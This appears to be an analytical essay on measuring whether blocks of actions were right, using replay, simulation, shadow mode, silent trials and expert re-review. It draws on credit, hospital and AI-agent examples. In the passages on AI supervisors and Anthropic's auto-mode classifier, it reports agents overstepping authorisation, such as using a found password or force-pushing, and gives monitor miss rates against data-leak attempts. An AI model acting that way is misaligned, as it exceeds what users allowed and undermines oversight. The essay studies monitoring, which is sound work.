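Suppose a reviewer blocks a €60 refund and the agent still completes the customer's request correctly, so the block looks harmless in the log. An analyst restores the saved state and runs the agent ten times with the block and ten times with the refund. It completes the request in six of the runs with the block and nine of the runs with the refund. The block therefore lowers the estimated completion rate by 30 percentage points, which suggests a false block. The analyst shouldn't compare the refund runs with the logged success, because that was a single run that might have turned out differently.

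With only ten runs each way, the margin of error is more than 30 points. The analyst would need more runs of this case, or a similar comparison across many blocked refunds, to conclude that the reviewer does harm.

### Five supervisors and 87 runs

Canale and Soulis also tested AI models as live supervisors, using recordings of 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones. Each supervisor watched the runs step by step, without knowing which would succeed, and saw every irreversible action before it took effect. It could let the action proceed or replace it with another, but could intervene only once per run.

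They averaged the causal repair over all 87 runs, counting a run without an intervention as zero, and subtracted 5 points for each intervention to represent the cost of interrupting the agent. The effect on failing runs is before this deduction:

| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Effect on failing runs (points) | False alarms in 25 succeeding runs | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
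| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol each intervened in all 62 failing runs and in three of the succeeding ones, so they would look equally good even in a log that marked which runs were heading for failure. Replay shows that DeepSeek's interventions raised the success rate by 43.5 percentage points and Sol's by 30.6, so the action a supervisor substitutes matters as much as noticing that something is wrong.

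Most differences between supervisors ranked next to each other could be due to chance. The top two did not differ significantly, and only 3 of the 10 pairwise comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests.

False alarms did almost no harm in this simulation, changing the results of succeeding runs by less than one point on average. Supervisors mostly issued a refund or sent an email themselves in place of the agent's action, and the agent then finished the task. In a real shop, a wrong refund could cost money, and a delayed one could annoy a customer. The 5-point charge for interruption is the researchers' own estimate, but charges from 0 to 20 points produced the same ranking.

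Four of the five models also took a different test on the same 62 failures, in which they saw the whole run, knew it had failed, and could replace any one action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points on this test, among the best results, but only +30.6 as a live supervisor, a statistically significant difference. The other three models showed no clear difference between the tests, so the study doesn't establish that this gap is common.

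GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions came earlier than the other supervisors'. In failing runs, 81 per cent of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the others. The agent still had to decide afterwards and could repeat its mistake. A manager choosing a supervisor by how well it explained past failures would have rated this model highly.

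These scores describe a selected set of 62 failures. The agents had failed each task at least twice in three attempts and rarely recovered when the researchers restarted the run. This consistency made the effect of a single change easier to measure, but many cases in ordinary work are less predictable. One small model produced 41 of the failures, and all the runs took place in one simulated shop.

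### What an organisation needs for a replay

For an AI agent, the snapshot in the decision record has to include the agent's conversation up to that point as well as the database. Without the conversation, the restored agent would have no record of why it was working on the database.

The analyst also needs copies of the agent's tools that respond like the real ones without affecting the outside world. If the replayed agent can send real email, replaying a blocked message to see whether it was harmful will send it. The agent has to stay the same too. Canale and Soulis note that companies change the models they offer online, but an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the old version.

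Whether these copies answer the question depends on the action:

| Blocked action | What a copy can show | What it cannot show without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder | Which files disappear and which programs stop working | Whether someone would have needed the files next month |
| Publish a report on a public website | Whether the upload succeeds and what it contains | Who would have read it and what they would have done |
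| Ship goods on credit | Whether there is enough stock | Whether the customer would have paid |

Pressure in a gas network falls between these cases. Engineers can calculate how pressure spreads through pipes, but an old main may be weaker than the plans suggest.

Replaying a coding agent's blocked command on a disposable machine that copies part of its environment is often enough to show whether the block was right. If the command deletes the machine's copy of a customer database that has no backup, the reviewer was right to block it. A harmless result is weaker evidence, because the command might have damaged something the machine doesn't copy, such as another company's server that relied on a deleted file.

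### A plausible future is not the missing one

Some AI models can generate a detailed continuation of almost any situation, but if one is asked what would have happened without a block, its answer may concern a different situation from the one in which the block occurred. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using driving world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would record if the car followed a chosen path.

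In one example, a car approaches a junction and a red car then emerges from a side street. An analyst asks what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new path and the video from before the change, but not the rest of the recording. That input doesn't include the red car, so the model can generate a realistic video without it.

A true counterfactual has to use what happened afterwards. Zhang and colleagues follow a standard three-step method from the theory of causation:

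- abduction: use the whole recording, including what followed the decision, to work out the state of the world at the time
- action: replace the original action with the alternative
- prediction: run the same world forward from there

The usual method estimates *p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′), where *Y* is the video, *H* is the history up to the decision and *a*′ is the alternative action. The counterfactual is *p*(*Y*<sub>*a*′</sub> | *H*, *F*<sup>+</sup>), where *Y*<sub>*a*′</sub> is the video under the alternative action and *F*<sup>+</sup> is what the camera recorded after the decision. The two differ whenever the later recording shows something the history did not.

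Nobody can check such a prediction against real driving, because a car takes only one path. The researchers therefore used a driving simulator to run the same world twice with different actions. Two world models used in the usual way failed to match the second run. Carrying details over from the original recording brought both models' predictions considerably closer to it without retraining.

Waymo's engineers already used this kind of evidence when they kept other road users on their actual paths in the first step. The wholesaler could do something similar. Its clerk blocked the patio heaters in November after the owner said the shop's lease would end in January. If the shop closed in January still owing money to other suppliers, an analyst should include that in any estimate of whether the shop would have paid for the heaters.

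However, the block itself can change what happens later. The shop may have closed because the block left it with no heaters to sell before Christmas. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at about the first second after the change, before other drivers have time to react. The wholesaler can't use such a short window because its invoice isn't due for 30 days.

### Checking a simulator against actions that were carried out

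The wholesaler can test a simulator on its 900 shipped orders, 45 of which went unpaid. It hides the payment results, uses the simulator to predict them, and compares the predictions with the actual results. It should check individual orders as well as the total, because a simulator could predict exactly 45 failures but identify only 15 of the real ones. Its predicted failure rate would be right, but it would still be unreliable for evaluating any single blocked order.

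A simulator that accurately predicts what happens to shipped orders may still be wrong about blocked ones. If the clerk blocks customers' orders because of unrecorded phone calls, a simulator tuned to the shipped orders will predict too few failures among the blocked ones. The error would show up only if a few blocked orders were released at random.

Waymo has tested its simulator by safely staging dangerous events on a test track. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes rerunning about 70 simulated scenarios there with the same software in a real car and soft mannequins in place of pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo required the simulations to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. It also required that, in most simulations, the simulated car be level with or ahead of the real car at the same moment.

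This is a cautious standard for deciding whether a car is safe enough, but it would give too much credit to the person supervising the car, because each extra simulated collision would look like one that the person had prevented. A simulator for evaluating blocks needs checks for both overestimating and underestimating harm.

Waymo also ran the full set of simulated tests about ten times with the same software to measure how much the results varied. In 95 per cent of comparisons, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5 per cent of the scenarios in the group. The simulator was therefore consistent, but it could still have made the same error in every run.

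Some checks cover only one part of a simulation. *RealEngine* (2025) presents a driving simulator that recreates real scenes. When the same driving models received simulated sensor data instead of real data, the average score for their planned routes changed by only about 1 per cent. But no other road user reacted to the car in this test, so it does not show whether the simulator predicts reactions correctly.

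Simulations are often checked against reality only narrowly. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving. Although 94 per cent reported some form of measurement or validation, only 26 per cent (61 studies) combined different kinds of measure, such as how well the sensors matched and how safely the car drove. Recorded real-world data can make a simulation more realistic, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict.

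A simulator can make two kinds of error. It gives false confidence when it misses a failure that would happen in reality, and it raises a false alarm when it reports one that would not. When it is used to evaluate blocked actions, false confidence makes a useful block look like a mistake, and a false alarm credits the reviewer with preventing a failure that would not have happened.

### When the result depends on people

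Conversations are harder to simulate than braking, because each reply changes what comes next. Suppose a model predicts each customer reaction correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a case involves 20 reactions. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole sequence right only about 36 per cent of the time. Some errors won't affect the result, but nobody can tell which ones from the simulation alone.

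Researchers often test AI agents on simulated customers played by language models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with real people. The models also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. Using simulated customers like these to estimate what a blocked action would have done would tend to make the action look safer than it was, and the block less useful.

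In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks in τ-bench. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so an analyst couldn't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so errors in judging blocked actions could affect some groups of customers more than others.

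These were short conversations with a definite task, but to evaluate a blocked order, the wholesaler would need to simulate a shop owner for a month, including the shop's sales, its other debts and the owner's choice of which supplier to pay first. If the owner paid in 700 of a thousand simulated versions, the 70 per cent would come from the model's assumptions, and running more versions would only reproduce them more precisely. The assistant had already estimated the risk of default before the clerk blocked the order, so the simulation would only add a second estimate of that risk unless it used evidence that the assistant lacked.

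## What does running a system in shadow mode reveal?

Shadow mode uses live cases, so it doesn't need a simulated shop owner. An organisation runs a system alongside its ordinary work and records the output, but nobody acts on it. Two different designs share the name:

- Shadowing the recommender: the AI system silently proposes an action in each case, while people decide as they would without it.
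- Shadowing the blocker: a check silently records which actions it would have blocked, while those actions go ahead.

### Hiding the assistant's proposals

Suppose the wholesaler is still deciding whether to use its assistant. For a month, the assistant reads all 1,000 incoming orders and records whether it would ship or refuse each one. The clerks never see these proposals:

| | Clerks shipped | Clerks refused |
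|---|---|---|
| Assistant would ship | 820 (795 paid, 25 unpaid) | 60 (no result) |
| Assistant would refuse | 80 (60 paid, 20 unpaid) | 40 (no result) |

The log contains every proposal, including the 140 that differed from the clerks' decisions. The proposals can't have influenced the clerks, which matters because people sometimes follow bad advice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram readings in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

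The manager can calculate that the assistant and the clerks agreed on 860 of 1,000 orders, or 86 per cent. But when bad cases are rare, high agreement is weak evidence of quality. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this with two AI models that each check 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. Both models agree with doctors on 95 notes, but one misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five and wrongly flags five safe notes.

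The manager can also check the assistant's refusals, because clerks shipped 80 of the orders it would have refused. Customers paid for 60 of those, so most of the refusals would have been mistakes. Shadow mode closes the record gap here but not the outcome gap, because 60 other orders that the assistant would have shipped were never sent and have no payment result. Of the 880 orders it would have shipped in total, between 25 and 85 would have gone unpaid, or 2.8 to 9.7 per cent.

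Shadow mode can also test the system's calibration, which is whether events it gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. This works well if the result doesn't depend on the decision. If the assistant forecasts how many orders will arrive next week, the wholesaler will learn the actual number regardless of what the clerks decide. But the wholesaler can check forecasts of non-payment only for shipped orders, and the assistant could be well calibrated on those and badly wrong about the rest.

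Running a system silently for longer won't reveal the effect of an action that nobody took. If the assistant suggests a discount for early payment and the clerk doesn't offer one, we can't observe how the customer would have responded. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, recommends silent trials that measure an outcome closely related to the one of interest, to see how a model performs under conditions unlike those in its training data. It still treats randomised trials as the way to find out whether the model helps patients.

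AI agents that work in several steps are particularly hard to shadow. Suppose an agent silently proposes restarting a server, but the engineer restores a backup instead. The agent's next proposal has to start from the restored backup. The log therefore never shows what the agent's plan would have led to, and an analyst would have to replay the case from a saved state to find out.

### Silent trials in hospitals

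Hospitals call this design a silent trial. The model runs on current patients where the hospital intends to use it, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Researchers at the children's hospital GOSH, for example, tested a model that predicts on admission how long a heart patient will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model ran for six months in 2024, covering 1,052 admissions, and that its predictions were stored where clinicians couldn't see them. Staff partly control how long a patient stays, so a doctor who saw a prediction of five days might have planned to discharge the patient on day five.

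A silent trial can expose failures that tests on old data missed. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper by Kwong and colleagues, describes a model for predicting whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages and the proportions with obstructions on the left and right had changed, and the images were in a different format. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

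Silent trials vary widely in their methods. A scoping review published in *Nature Health* in early 2026 mapped the research on silent trials of medical AI, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises its findings. Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and reports of others lacked details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist for running such trials, though a project led by one of the review's co-authors is developing some.

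*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, covered 18 studies of medical AI after the development stage. Models that performed well on past data often did worse on new patients or in other hospitals. The review found few studies that monitored AI in live use, and many of those concerned radiology.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a system that reads doctors' notes about patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug. The system looks for six side effects and records the severity of each, whether the doctor attributed it to the drug, and how certain the doctor was. It labels current and past events separately, so each note gets 36 labels.

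From May to July 2025, the system silently processed 884 notes, and the researchers compared its labels with human review. For current events, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.92 in an earlier test on 263 old notes and 0.72 in the silent trial. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only whether a side effect was present, while the second combines severity, attribution and certainty, each reduced to a yes-or-no label. But attribution and certainty also scored 0.92 or higher for current events in the earlier test, so the change in measure probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

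This case suited a silent trial because the right label depends on what the doctor wrote, not on what anyone does with the system's output. The human answers are still an imperfect standard. The system's severity grades matched human review in 62 per cent of notes, but research staff often disagreed with each other when they graded notes without AI in a separate experiment.

Gallifant and colleagues had to show staff the system's output to find out whether it helped them. Seventeen staff reviewed notes with and without assistance. With it, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff were more likely to get every label right, but their accuracy on severity alone didn't clearly improve. They also agreed with each other much more often, though this may be partly because they accepted the same suggestions, right or wrong.

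Accurate predictions in a silent trial are not enough to show that a system will benefit patients. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a recommendation, and that the treatment they choose may not be carried out. The same model can therefore produce different results in two hospitals.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Once staff can see a system's warnings, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a warning is correct and the treatment it prompts works, the patient stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm in the log.

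Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and the system warns about 100 of them:

| | Warned: 100 patients | Not warned: 900 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate if staff saw no warnings | 60 | 20 |
| Deteriorate when staff act on the warnings | 15 | 20 |

In a silent trial, 60 per cent of the warnings would prove correct, and the system would identify 60 of the 80 patients who deteriorated, or 75 per cent. If staff acted on the same warnings and prevented 45 of those cases, only 15 per cent of the warnings would look correct, and the system would appear to have identified 15 of 35 patients, or 43 per cent. Both figures fall as staff prevent more of the cases that the system identifies.

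Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive corrections for this. For the share of warnings that are correct, the correction adds back the cases that the warnings prevented:

- true share = observed share + (cases prevented / patients warned) = 15% + 45/100 = 60%

Nobody observes the 45 prevented cases, so the analyst must estimate them from the treatment's effect and the change in how often staff use it. If the treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 50 percentage points on average, and the warnings lead staff to treat 90 more patients, the warnings prevent 45 cases. The results for patients without a warning need no correction, provided the system affects treatment only through its warnings.

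In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, extra treatment made a model look much worse even though its predictions hadn't changed. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent catch rate was off by about 40 per cent of its true value, and the apparent share of correct warnings by about 65 per cent. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

On real data, the correction needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors treat the patients they consider most ill, often for reasons missing from the record, so estimating that effect again requires assuming that the record is complete. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

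The alternative is to run a small, permanent silent trial by hiding the warnings for some randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues accept that this gives accurate results but see an ethical problem once staff rely on the warnings, because patients without them may get worse care.

Misreading the decline can lead a hospital to retrain or abandon a model that works. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which this feedback made successful models appear to deteriorate. Monitoring that accounts for the feedback could prevent harmful retraining.

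A silent trial removes only the treatment that the system would have prompted. Doctors still notice on their own that some patients are ill and treat them. If that treatment works, the system's silent warning about the same patient will look like a false alarm. The trial therefore measures how well the system predicts deterioration under ordinary care, not how ill the patients would have become without treatment.

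Some hospitals run one model silently while another is live. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had replaced a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, with a newer version. The new model sent alerts to staff while the old one calculated scores in the background. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

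The live alerts could have biased this comparison in either direction. An alert that prompted early antibiotics might have prevented organ damage, which would make the alert look false. But the study's definition of sepsis also required a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so prompting staff to order both could help make the alert look correct. The old model ran silently, but it was judged on the same patients, whose treatment the new model's alerts may have changed. Sepsis rates after the switch were similar to earlier ones, so there is no sign of a large net effect.

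Wong and colleagues also tested whether the new model could identify sepsis before staff suspected it. They counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model correctly identified, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. Since the alerts were live, some of those orders may have been responses to them, which a silent trial would have ruled out.

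### Letting actions go ahead while a check stays silent

Now suppose the wholesaler is considering an automated check that would run after the clerks. For a month, the check examines the 900 orders that the clerks allowed and records which ones it would have blocked. All 900 still ship:

| | Paid | Unpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check would have allowed | 815 | 18 | 833 |
| Check would have blocked | 40 | 27 | 67 |
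| Total | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The manager can see that the check would have made 40 false blocks, because those 40 customers received their goods and paid. It would have stopped 27 of the 45 bad orders, or 60 per cent. With a £1,000 loss on each unpaid order and a £200 profit on each paid one, the blocks would have prevented £27,000 in losses and given up £8,000 in profit. In effect, the wholesaler has released every order the check would have blocked, so no weighting is needed.

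It also lost the £27,000, since the check protected nobody while it was silent. With a new check, the organisation is no worse off than before. Switching an existing check to shadow mode is riskier, and Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that disabling an AI model that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard. They recommend verifying the fallback first. When such a model stays live, they want clinicians to review random samples of both what it rejects and what it accepts.

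The 60 per cent measures what the check would add to the clerks' work. It doesn't cover the 100 orders the clerks blocked, so the manager can't use it to decide whether the check could replace the clerks.

Shadow-mode results also apply only to the version that ran. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which a second AI model reviewed possible errors. Changing only that model's instruction raised the share it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. A company that adjusts its check after the shadow period would need to test it again.

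Would-be blocks are harder to count when an agent takes several connected actions. If an agent downloads a script, runs it and then deletes it, a shadow-mode check might flag all three actions, but a live block on the download would have prevented the other two. An analyst can avoid overcounting by counting only the first flag in each chain, but the log still won't show what the agent would have done after a real block.

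### Anthropic's test on recorded actions

A company can also run a check on recorded actions, which is quicker than waiting for new ones. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported tests of the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. The classifier's first stage quickly decides whether to flag an action, and errs towards flagging. Its second stage reasons about each flagged action before blocking or allowing it.

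Anthropic used three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage removed most of the false blocks but let more of these actions through.

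In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

There are only 52 overeager actions because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session for each one, and someone had to capture and label it. With 9 misses in 52, the true miss rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The article doesn't explain why the 6.6 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, but these rates may be averages over repeated runs.

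The set isn't a random sample either. The actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions as people, its true miss rate is higher than 17 per cent. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives, which could make its results better than they would be on new cases.

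An action that an employee denied has no result, so "overeager" is a judgement that the action exceeded the user's wishes, not a finding that it did harm. The article doesn't name who made these judgements or describe the standard they applied.

It also doesn't explain how Anthropic established that the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless. If all 10,000 were counted as harmless, a rate of 0.4 per cent would be 40 blocks. If 10 of those blocks had stopped dangerous actions, the true false-block rate would be about 0.3 per cent. The classifier could also have allowed some dangerous actions, which the 0.4 per cent rate would not include.

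It is also unclear which calls the 10,000 include. In auto mode, file reads and edits within a project skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, all 40 blocks would be among the other 5,000, and the rate for calls that the classifier reviews would be 0.8 per cent.

The synthetic set avoids the shortage of real examples, but it covers only data leaks, many of them disguised. Its miss rate is lower, at 5.7 per cent, possibly because leaks are easier to recognise than overeager actions, or because invented attempts are easier to recognise than real ones.

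These rates don't show what share of the classifier's blocks would be correct in use, because that depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 others, so one block in six would be correct. If 100 were dangerous, it would stop about 83, and two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. The article doesn't estimate how common dangerous actions are.

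Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. The first claim follows from the results, since a user without checks would have stopped none of the 52 actions. The second is harder to assess because Anthropic didn't measure how many of the 52 a careful person would stop. The employees' original decisions wouldn't be a fair measure, since some of the actions are in the set only because an employee denied them.

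## Can expert re-review and planted test cases measure the reviewers?

To find out how many dangerous actions a careful person would stop, an organisation first has to know which actions were dangerous. It can ask experts to judge past cases again, or plant cases with a known right answer among a reviewer's ordinary work. Neither method requires carrying out a blocked action.

### Judging past cases again

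The wholesaler's manager could ask a credit analyst from outside the team to review the 100 blocked orders. An analyst who knew that clerks had blocked them all would probably look for reasons to agree. The manager should mix in a random sample of shipped orders and hide the clerks' decisions, along with anything that reveals them, such as a payment date. The clerks' notes should also be edited so that the analyst learns that the owner's lease ends in January, but not that the clerk blocked the order because of it.

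The manager can also test the analyst on the shipped orders, since the accounts show which of those customers paid. If the analyst can't pick out the unpaid orders, the manager has little reason to trust the analyst's opinion of the blocked ones.

The manager must also choose between asking whether the clerk decided sensibly and asking whether the customer would have paid. At the wholesaler's costs, a clerk should block any order with more than about a 17 per cent chance of default. It is therefore sensible to block every order with a 20 per cent chance of default, even though four in five of those customers would have paid.

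### Patients whose recovery nobody could observe

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate missing outcomes on a large scale. Of the 2,391 patients they studied who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, so nobody could observe whether they would have woken with continued treatment. The study involved no AI recommendation, but most of these outcomes were missing because of a human decision.

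Three or four experts at a time met by video, examined each patient's scans and brain recordings, and asked questions. Each expert then privately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive, choosing one of seven ranges from zero to more than 50 per cent. The 38 experts made 4,381 estimates in 1,032 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per estimate.

| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients | Share |
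|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, some higher | 686 | 47.9% |
| All 1% or higher | 227 | 15.9% |

The experts disagreed in nearly half of the cases, although they typically described themselves as very certain. The study's main finding is that at least one expert put the chance at 1 per cent or more for 63.8 per cent of patients. That figure would probably rise with larger panels, because adding experts makes it more likely that at least one will give such an estimate. It also depends on the low 1 per cent threshold. All the experts put the chance at 10 per cent or more for only 18 patients.

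Even so, the estimates are more informative than worst-case bounds. If every patient with a missing outcome might have recovered, the share of good outcomes in the whole group could be anywhere from 26 to 86 per cent. Elmer and colleagues consider that range too wide to be useful.

The experts knew that these patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely in hindsight. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support from patients who look unlikely to recover. Those patients then die, which seems to confirm the prediction. Experts from the treating hospital gave slightly lower estimates than outsiders. These insiders may have shared their colleagues' pessimism, or the outsiders may have been less sure about an unfamiliar hospital.

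As a check, the researchers hid the files of 30 patients who had recovered among the other cases. No expert put any of these patients' chances at 25 per cent or less. But these files ran until the patients left hospital, so they may have contained clear signs of recovery that a file ending in an early death could not. The check also included no patients known to have done badly, so it couldn't show whether any experts were too optimistic.

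Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to evaluate models that predict recovery. Their data covered 2,497 patients, 1,429 of them with a missing outcome and three to five expert estimates each. They judged each model separately on patients with known outcomes and on patients for whom they had only expert opinion:

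| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 41 points |
| Trained to match experts closely as well | 0.88 | 0.41 | 5 points |

The two models were equally good at ranking patients, which is what AUC measures, so a standard test would have shown no difference between them. Yet they predicted very different chances of recovery for the patients with missing outcomes. The model that matched the experts also predicted poorly for patients with known outcomes, because it lowered its predictions even for people who had recovered. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was higher (worse) than the 0.25 a model would get by predicting 50 per cent for everyone.

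Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a record of what experts believe, not as true outcomes. A model that agrees more closely with the experts therefore isn't necessarily more accurate about the patients who died.

### Were doctors right to override medication alerts?

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly. Here, overriding a warning lets the prescription go ahead, so researchers can observe the patient's later health. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of these overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors overrode 46 to 96 per cent of alerts, and raters who later checked the overrides judged 29 to 100 per cent of them appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the share judged appropriate ranged from zero in one study to 84 per cent in another.

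Raters within a study usually agreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were applying written criteria that their own team had set in advance. An override could count as appropriate because the doctor had entered an acceptable reason, such as "will monitor", and Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the monitoring took place. Raters could therefore agree by applying the same rules even if those rules failed to identify safe prescriptions.

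Shared criteria don't always produce agreement either. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked for major errors in 40 randomly chosen data analyses, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three reviewers rated each analysis by the same criteria, but their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale similar to kappa.

One intensive-care study in the review by Poly and colleagues compared the raters' judgements with what happened to patients. It found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The judgements therefore had some relation to harm, though hindsight could explain part of the difference if raters saw the injury in the patient's chart before judging the override. Most inappropriate overrides led to no injury, so counting each one as an injury would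 greatly overstate the harm.

Reviewing only the overrides also misses the opposite mistake of obeying a pointless alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* covers 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they did not. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole hospital may have been higher.

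### When experts share the reviewers' mistakes

Asking more experts helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges, built on seven families of models, that was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

- number of independent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2.

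Human experts can have the same problem. If the clerks and the analyst all learned to distrust shops in a certain district, the analyst will approve the clerks' prejudiced blocks. A second analyst with the same training will too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Only actual payment results can show that a belief they all share is wrong.

### Correcting many judgements with a few results

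Two-phase sampling combines cheap judgements on many cases with true results on a few. Suppose the analyst judges all 100 blocked orders, and the wholesaler also has payment results for the 20 that it released at random, 12 of which went unpaid:

| | Analyst expects payment | Analyst expects default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked orders | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Released at random | 5 | 15 | 20 |
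| Released and unpaid | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The estimate starts from the analyst's average judgement and corrects it by the average error on the released orders:

- estimated share of bad orders = (sum of *ŷ* over all *N* orders) / *N* + (sum of (*y* − *ŷ*) over the *n* released orders) / *n*

Here *ŷ* is 1 if the analyst expects default and 0 otherwise, and *y* is 1 if the customer did default. The analyst expected 15 defaults among the released orders, but only 12 occurred:

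- 70/100 + (12 − 15)/20 = 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55

About 55 of the blocked orders were therefore bad, and the clerks' catch rate was 55/(55 + 45), or 55 per cent. The analyst's uncorrected judgements would have given 61 per cent. The correction uses the doubly robust estimator again, with a person's opinion in place of a model's prediction, so the estimated number of bad orders is unbiased even if the analyst's judgement is poor.

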